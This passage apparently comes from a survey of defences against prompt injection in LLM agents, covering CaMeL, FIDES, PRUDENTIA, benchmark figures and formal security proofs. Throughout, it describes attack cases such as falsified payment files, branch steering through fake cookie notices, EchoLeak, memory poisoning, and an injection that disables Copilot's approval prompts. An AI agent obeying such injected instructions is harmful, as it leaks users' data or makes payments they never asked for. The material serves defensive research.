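If users can extend a language, it might grow until nobody can check it. CBCL prevents this with three rules for extensions, called dialects. A dialect can't expand without limit, has to stay within the resource limits it declares, and can't change the core vocabulary. O'Connor proved the rules' safety properties in the proof checker Lean and produced a parser that comes with a proof.

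CBCL and multi-CaMeL solve different problems, so an agent system could reasonably use both. CBCL's strict grammar ensures that both agents find the same structure in a message, but a field that allows free text can still hold an injection. Multi-CaMeL tracks which parts of a message came from outsiders but doesn't restrict their form.

### Valid values can be false

A type check confirms that a value is a number, and a label shows where it came from, but neither shows whether an order number of 1044 should have been 1043.

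*APEX* (2026) describes one of AgentDojo's banking tasks in detail. A landlord's notice announces a €100 rent increase, and the user asks the agent to adjust the regular payment. An attacker has added to the notice an instruction to send the rent to a different account. APEX lets the notice supply only the amount of the increase and takes the account from the bank's own records, so it rejects the attacker's account. But if the attacker had changed €100 to €1,000, these restrictions would not have caught the change, because the notice is allowed to supply that number and the format would still have been valid.

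In both attacks that succeeded against Randori, the user asked the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The agent followed the user's instruction but relied on a falsified file. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers had encountered the same case and considered it beyond what their system should prevent. Several independently built systems have failed on this case or a similar one, in which an AI travel agent quotes a malicious hotel review word for word. Garby and colleagues take these failures as a limit of tracking where data comes from, whatever the system's design.

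False information can also change which branch of its own program an agent follows. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that control a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planning model writes a program that covers many situations, such as what to do if a website shows a cookie notice. An attacker can't add a step, but a fake cookie notice in an advertisement can lead the agent to a malicious website through an existing branch. The researchers call this "branch steering". They tried checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code and using a second model to confirm what the first one saw. They also built attacks aimed at the weaknesses of each check.

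Policies don't help much here because the same click can open a menu or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. By contrast, a policy for sending email can check the recipient and the contents.

### When the next step depends on the text

In many tasks the user doesn't know in advance what needs doing. A user who asks an agent to complete a to-do list wants it to follow the instructions on the list. If an outsider can add to the list, what the user wants conflicts with the security rule.

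Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether one fixed sequence of actions could complete them whatever the data contained.

| Set of tasks | Next step depends on what the agent reads |
|---|---|
| Office | 5% |
| Travel | 10% |
| Banking | 44% |
| Slack | 43% |

This explains much of why these designs limit agents more in some applications than in others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to work for most uses of an email and calendar assistant, because outsiders' emails shouldn't determine which actions it takes. But many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it, and Costa and colleagues consider most of FIDES's failures in banking to be intended behavior.

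A planning model can prepare for uncertainty by writing more branches. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo averaged about 52 lines and four branches. Their own programs for controlling a computer had about 213 lines and 40 branches, and roughly half of each program was fallbacks that didn't run. Even so, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models had without this protection. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19%, so planning ahead can also help a weak model.

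*CapLite* (2026) shows that agents running on small models can be hard to protect. Its agents, tested on eight small models, completed only 25.6% of tasks when nobody was attacking. Removing the component that checks where values come from let 106 of 7,432 attacks succeed, and it raised task completion by only 5.6 percentage points. Most of the unfinished tasks must therefore have another cause, likely the small models' limited ability to plan.

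### Somebody has to write the policies

CaMeL and FIDES can only enforce policies that someone has written, using labels that someone has assigned. Labels are sometimes easy to work out. For example, FIDES assumes that an email's sender and recipients are allowed to read it, though the email may since have reached other people. A shared folder of old documents is harder to label, because there may be no one who remembers who wrote each one.

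*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* objects that policies on what an agent may release have to be written for each task and don't single out what an injection has added. For example, an accountant's assistant should send clients invoices but not salary details, while a recruiter's assistant may need to send salary details.

Progent, a runtime monitor that allows only the tools a task needs, can have a model write its policy for each new request. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. The NOMOS system instead turns a company's written rules into checks on tool calls and verifies those checks before the agent runs. No model helps decide whether to allow a call, so an injection can't change that decision by misleading a model. But the checks are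 limited by the written rules, which may not cover every tool.

Other successors to CaMeL also do their checking before the agent acts. CaMeLoT checks programs using temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), a cloud model writes programs that process secret documents it never sees, and a trusted local model reads them. The programming language's type system rejects any program that would reveal a secret to the cloud model, so the program never starts. According to Garby and colleagues, this system stopped all but one of 1,926 attacks on AgentDojo.

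### Approvals and habit

When a policy blocks an action, the agent can ask the user to approve it. The agent can then still complete the task, and a person decides whether to allow the risky step. But a person who sees the same question 50 times a day may stop reading it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that even a careful user could miss data hidden in invisible characters, and that reviewing an email is harder on a smartwatch or through a voice assistant than on a desktop screen.

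They also warn against exempting actions that seem safe. An agent that may email colleagues without asking can't leak data to outsiders through those emails, but an injected instruction could make it ask a colleague to approve something dangerous.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) names GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's computer-use tool as commercial agents that already ask for approval before taking consequential actions. In Microsoft's code editor, Copilot can read without asking but needs approval for other tool calls.

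Kolluri and colleagues, a Microsoft group that includes most of FIDES's developers, argue that this makes the usual comparison unfair. Studies test a protected agent with no human help and compare it with an unprotected one that can do anything without asking. A company that cares about security wouldn't run the unprotected agent that way. So they made the basic agent ask before every consequential action and made the protected agents ask only when an action broke a policy. They then counted the approvals that each needed across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. These are their results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

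| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic, with labels and policies | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA, the successor to FIDES, gives the planning model the policies so it can look for a way to finish the task without breaking them. It can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action separately. If a trusted colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user gives one approval instead of ten. That approval matters more, however, because any injection in the endorsed document is then treated as trusted.

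PRUDENTIA did even better on WASP, a benchmark that uses imitations of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted the basic agent 15% to 61% of the time, depending on the model and the site. None diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals, took about as many steps as the basic agent and completed at least as many tasks. But the only tasks in WASP are posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither depends on what other people have written.

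### Are these designs too restrictive?

Garby and colleagues agree with the goal of tracking where data comes from but consider CaMeL and FIDES too rigid, because both systems build the split between two models into their architecture. They would rather give programmers separate tools for starting, copying and clearing a model's conversation, so that programmers can choose how much isolation each program needs. They also say CaMeL's policies are so strict that many tasks become impossible.

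These methods may also not transfer well to every kind of agent. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents that work through a command line, where a single tool can do almost anything the computer can. A check modelled on CaMeL left the success rate of attacks roughly unchanged. Progent reduced the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with results. Of the defences added in this part of the study, only one, which trained the model to resist injections, measurably improved security. *INFUSE* tested simplified versions of the systems, and the CaMeL-style check covered only commands, so the results don't show that CaMeL itself would fail. They do suggest that a policy helps little when it can't distinguish harmless commands from harmful ones.

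Supporters reply that computer security has always worked by restricting programs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls for the measures that protect other software: separating instructions from data, confining untrusted components and tracking where information goes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues present the loss of generality as necessary for a guarantee, and many businesses need an agent for only a few jobs anyway. The shop's agent could answer delivery questions under any of the stricter designs.

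Stronger models should complete some of the tasks that agents now fail under these designs. FIDES and multi-CaMeL both lost fewer tasks with stronger models, which make fewer mistakes with variables and separate channels. But a stronger model can't complete a task that a policy forbids. CaMeL's policies blocked almost as many banking tasks for GPT-5.2 as for MiMo-v2.5, and both models completed only 37.5% of the banking tasks with the policies on. To recover the blocked tasks, someone has to relax a policy, endorse the data or approve the action, and an attacker can try to exploit each of these decisions.

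## What has been proved about these limits?

No attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against FIDES or against CaMeL with its policies switched on. But this result covers only the attacks in the benchmark. If 1,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%. Even that estimate assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones tested, and attackers have good reason to try different ones.

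*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that reported attack success rates can be far too low. Its adapted attacks got past 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported rates near zero. Against two defences that work by changing the prompt, AgentDojo's standard attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while an adapted attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

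A proof can cover every attacker who fits a stated description, including those who use methods nobody has thought of yet. The proof first needs an exact statement of what the agent has to guarantee, and the classical statement doesn't suit agents.

### Why noninterference is too strict

Noninterference, which dates from 1982, requires that secrets never affect what an outsider sees. Write Obs(a, s) for everything an attacker observes after sending the content a to a system that holds the secret s. The system is noninterferent if

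Obs(a, s₁) = Obs(a, s₂)

for every a and every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂.

An agent that summarises email for its owner and sends nothing to anyone else can meet this standard. An assistant that answers meeting requests with its owner's free hours can't, because its replies depend on the calendar. Noninterference therefore rules out an assistant that does what its owner wants. Researchers often relax the rule through declassification, a written policy on what a system may release, but then someone again has to write a policy for each task.

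Counting every obeyed instruction as a breach would also be too strict. For example, an email that doesn't ask for a meeting might order the assistant to send the owner's free hours. If the assistant obeys, the attacker learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, the computer scientist Brijesh Dongol compares a deployed agent with a reference agent. A trusted planner fixes a single plan before either agent reads any untrusted content, and both agents run that plan under the same runtime monitor. The deployed agent's model may obey instructions in what it reads, while the reference agent's model never does. The deployed agent is relatively secure if it leaks only what the reference agent also leaks.

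The idea comes from research on processors, which save time by predicting which instructions they will need next and running them early. The Spectre attack showed that this can expose secrets. Dongol and others defined a program as relatively secure if running it with prediction leaks nothing that running it without prediction wouldn't.

To define a leak, take two runs r₁ and r₂ that may hold different secrets. They leak if the attacker sends the same content in both but observes different things:

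Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

For every leaking pair of the deployed agent, the reference agent must have a leaking pair with the same secrets, though the attacker's email to it may be different. The meeting assistant therefore passes, since a genuine meeting request makes the reference agent reveal the same free hours. If the assistant also has access to a reset code and an injection makes it send the code, it fails, because no email makes the reference agent send the code.

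Relative security limits which secrets an attacker can tell apart, but not how quickly. Dongol gives the example of an agent that tells anyone whether their guess at a secret is right. If an injection makes the agent send the whole secret, it still satisfies relative security, because for any two possible secrets some guess would have told them apart. If the secret is a four-digit code, an attacker might need 9,999 guesses to learn from the agent without the injection what the injection reveals at once. A stricter version, uniform relative security, rules this out by fixing the reference agent's input without regard to the secret.

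### The summariser and the fence theorem

Dongol's simplest example is an agent that summarises an email for a user, Alice. Its plan is to look up her account number, read the email and show her a summary. The agent also has a tool for fetching web pages, which the plan doesn't use. An attacker sends an email telling the agent to fetch a page from the attacker's site, with the account number in the address.

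Two runs have the same email but different account numbers. If the model obeys the email, the attacker's site receives a different address in each run. The reference agent fetches nothing in either run, so the leak is new and the attacked agent isn't relatively secure.

Now suppose the monitor has a fence that revokes the fetching tool when the agent reads the email. The model can still attempt the call, but the monitor blocks it and the attacker sees nothing.

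The fence theorem extends this result to every plan. It guarantees relative security under four conditions:

- The monitor revokes every tool that an injection can call when the agent first reads untrusted content.
- Nothing restores those tools later in the run.
- Each injection is a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so the timing doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's refusals.

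Within these limits the attacker controls the model, choosing the schedule and which texts the model treats as instructions. An injected call can contain any secret in the agent's memory. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on how well the model resists injections. The condition on timing is unrealistic, because a real model's decisions can depend on everything it has read. This probably matters little here, since the monitor refuses the call no matter when it comes, but Dongol leaves the realistic case to future work.

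The proof follows the two agents step by step. Call an agent tainted once its context contains untrusted content, and call the monitor closed once it has revoked the tools. Throughout the run,

tainted ⇒ closed

When the deployed agent makes an injected call, the monitor refuses it and the reference agent waits. The two agents take all other steps together, so the attacker sees the same messages from both. For agents that run indefinitely, the theorem also requires that the model doesn't obey injections forever, because then it would never get back to its plan.

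The proof assistant Isabelle checked the whole theory, which runs to about 31,600 lines. Dongol produced the theorems and proofs with help from Anthropic's Claude Code. Isabelle can't check that a real product matches the mathematical model, which rests on seven assumptions. One is that showing the user a reply doesn't trigger anything the attacker can see, such as an image loading. Copilot didn't meet that assumption when EchoLeak worked against it.

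A fence doesn't hinder the summariser, whose plan never fetches a page, but it would make the task impossible for an agent that has to reply to email, like the shop's. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same tools. Even a monitor that denies every call satisfies relative security, so developers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

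### Where the fence has to go

A plan can also impose the restriction itself by locking the sending tool at a chosen point. In the next example, the agent reads an attacker's email and a secret, and only the point where the plan locks the tool varies.

| Fence | When the plan locks the tool | What an injected message can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Before it reads the email | Nothing, because the monitor refuses the message |
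| Middle | After the email but before the secret | Data already in memory, such as notes from an earlier session |
| Late | After the email and the secret | The secret |

On a processor, a barrier can go just before the instruction that would leak. That doesn't work for an agent, because the injection adds its own leaking call, which the model may make at any point after reading the email.

Restoring the tool too soon also causes a leak. One of Dongol's agents runs in a loop and regains its sending tool with each new report from its owner. In the second round, the attacker's first email is still in the context, so the model can obey it and send the new report. Starting a fresh model session each time the tool comes back prevents this leak.

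Long-term memory can defeat this defense. In Dongol's model of SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT's memory, each new session starts by loading the saved instruction, when the agent already has its image tool back. The defense works again if it treats the memory as untrusted content.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

An agent that has to reply to email can ask for approval instead. Suppose Alice approves each reply, but her approval allows the agent's next message whatever it contains. After she approves a reply, an injection can make the agent send out her private data before it sends the reply. That message uses up her approval, so the monitor then blocks the reply she wanted.

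If Alice approves the exact message, only that message can go out. An attacker who sees only the content and order of messages then learns nothing new, but one who can also time them might. Suppose an injection makes the agent try to send Alice's private data, and the data happens to match the reply she approved. The monitor allows the call, so the message leaves one step earlier than planned, and the attacker learns from the timing that the data and the reply are identical.

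Dongol reached verdicts on 25 small agents, and several of those verdicts depend on what the attacker can see. For example, an injection can make an agent try a tool that works only if a private setting is on. The attempt reveals the setting only if the attacker can see the refusal, perhaps in an error message.

The definition can miss a leak when the attacker sees only the content and order of messages, because it then compares only runs in which the same number of messages reach the attacker between one read and the next. For example, an injection could make an agent fetch a permitted page only when a secret is 0. Anyone who sees the visits to that page would learn something about the secret, but this version of the definition never compares the run with the fetch to the run without it. The version that includes timing does detect the leak.

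### What lies outside the proof

Dongol excludes several kinds of attack and agent:

- hijacking without a leak, such as an injected payment
- systems of several agents
- side channels, such as the size of encrypted messages on a network
- poisoned tools, which carry hidden instructions in their descriptions, although an appendix models one version
- tools whose answers depend on the question, such as a search engine run by the attacker
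- agents whose model chooses every call

The last exclusion probably matters most in practice. Ordinary agents choose one step at a time, so they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow.

Because of the single-call condition, the theorem also doesn't cover injections that run a whole program. Such a program might overwrite a variable that the plan sends later, causing a leak through one of the plan's own messages, which a fence would not stop. Dongol proves a version of the theorem for injected programs, but it requires the agent to discard whatever they write and the fence to block their reads as well as their calls.

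Removing a permission can also make an agent fail relative security when it passed before. Suppose a plan sends a secret to the attacker by design, and an injection makes the agent reveal the same secret by fetching a web page. The agent passes because the reference agent leaks the secret too. If the monitor revokes the sending tool, the reference agent no longer leaks the secret, but the deployed agent still leaks it through the web request and now fails.

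### Hijacks that leak nothing

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the method to hijacking. An agent has relative integrity if, whenever something other than its trusted inputs changes what it does, the reference agent could have done the same things in the same order. The reference agent must have the same trusted inputs, but its other inputs, such as an email it reads, may differ.

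Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The agent fails the test if it obeys an instruction in the invoice to make an extra payment to Mallory, the attacker, because the reference agent never pays twice. It also fails if it obeys an instruction to delete the email afterwards. But it passes if it obeys an instruction to pay Mallory instead of Bob. The reference agent pays whoever the invoice names, so the attacker could have got the same result by writing Mallory's name in the payee field. The weakness is in the plan, and the remedy is to change it, for example so that it pays only the user's contacts.

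An agent can pass one test and fail the other.

| Case | Relatively secure? | Relative integrity? |
|---|---|---|
| A bill tells an AgentDojo banking agent to pay the attacker as well | Yes | No |
| EchoLeak | No | Yes |
| An instruction in a source file makes GitHub Copilot turn off its approval prompts and run a command | Yes | No |
| A model at a support desk accepts a customer it should have refused | Yes | Yes |

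EchoLeak passes the integrity test because Copilot's answers could include images even without an attack, and a legitimate email could have led to a request for the same image address.

The support desk passes both tests but is still plainly broken. Its agent should release a customer's order details only if an email contains the right credential, and it uses a model to check. One misleading email makes the model accept any customer. The desk passes the leak test because the reference agent also confirms whether a credential is correct, and it passes the action test because the reference agent sends the same details to an honest customer. But no single email makes the reference agent release the details of two different customers.

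Dongol therefore adds relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to match both the leak and the actions. The worry is realistic. In Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect accounts with prompts, one 18-character input got past 43 defences that relied on a model to check an access code. Dongol picked those 43 as examples, so they don't show how common the weakness is. Having an ordinary program check the access code fixes this weakness.

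The fence theorem holds for integrity and robustness too, but a fence would also stop the banking agent from paying the bill the user wanted to pay. A list of approved payees blocks far less. It stops payments to unknown accounts but not a second payment to a biller on the list.

### Other proofs and definitions

According to Garby and colleagues, FIDES has a noninterference theorem for one particular agent loop. CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and one of the gaps they found in its labelling shows why such a theorem would help. CaMeL labels a variable as secret when the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. Suppose a program marks every customer as rich, then removes the mark if the customer's secret balance is low. For a customer with a high balance, the program skips that branch, so the mark keeps its public label even though it now reveals that the balance is not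 low.

The noninterference theorem by Garby and colleagues covers every program in their language. The theorem compares the probabilities of outcomes because a model's output is partly random. It does not cover what an observer might learn from whether a program finishes. The secrecy guarantee still holds if an agent endorses untrusted data.

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, cover agents that choose their own steps, which the fence theorem can't. PerMIT hides untrusted memory from the main model until someone confirms the exact text at a gate. One theorem, which the proof assistant Lean has checked, guarantees that each value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something confirmed for that tool. Another compares two runs r₁ and r₂ with the same user input and the same random choices:

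DT(r₁) = DT(r₂) ⇒ Beh(r₁) = Beh(r₂)

DT is the record of everything the gate displayed and every decision made there, and Beh is what the model did. Untrusted text that never appears at the gate therefore has no influence.

The guarantee depends entirely on the decisions at the gate. A confirmation covers one value for one tool and remains valid for later calls. If a user confirms an address for one email and a paragraph for another email, the agent is therefore also allowed to send that paragraph to that address. A language model can make the decisions instead of a person, but an attacker might then be able to mislead it.

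Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, offer definitions instead of a guarantee. In their framework, an action is secure if it meets four conditions:

- The agent is pursuing a goal that the user may set.
- The action serves that goal.
- The instructions behind the action come from an authorised source.
- Data goes only where permissions allow.

Checking these requires five ideal functions, including one that identifies which inputs caused the model to act. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that real systems can only approximate these functions. Relative security avoids this difficulty because it does not require establishing why a model made a call.

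Their formula is also flawed because its condition on sources never excludes anything. The formula waives that condition whenever the action serves the user's goal, which every secure action must already do. In one of their own examples, a recipe website tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment methods to use. They call this a violation, but because the purchase serves the user's goal, the formula classifies it as secure if the other conditions hold.

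### The same form as the flat-array proof

Dongol's method resembles Dullien's proof that one flipped bit doesn't help an attacker against the flat array. Both compare a corrupted system with an uncorrupted one to determine what the attacker gains. Without the corruption, the attacker may have to act differently to get the same result, by sending up to 10,000 extra messages to Dullien's server, or by using a genuine request instead of an injection in the case of the meeting assistant.

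Both proofs carry a limit over from the uncorrupted system to the corrupted one. Dongol, for example, proves that if the reference agent discloses at most a certain amount, a relatively secure agent discloses no more than that amount. Neither proof shows that the uncorrupted system is safe. Dullien assumes that nobody can beat the guessing bound without a flip, and an agent whose plan emails passwords to strangers can be relatively secure.

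The two systems differ in how they withstand corruption. Dullien lists everything a corruption might do. Dongol has no such list, and instead lets the attacker decide what the model does and relies on the monitor to refuse the resulting calls. The flat array keeps all its functions, while a fenced agent is safe only because it has lost some of its tools.

Dullien's result limits the probability that an attacker succeeds, whereas relative security involves no probabilities and only determines whether a new leak is possible. The guarantee for voting among separately trained models is closer to Dullien's, because it is also a number.
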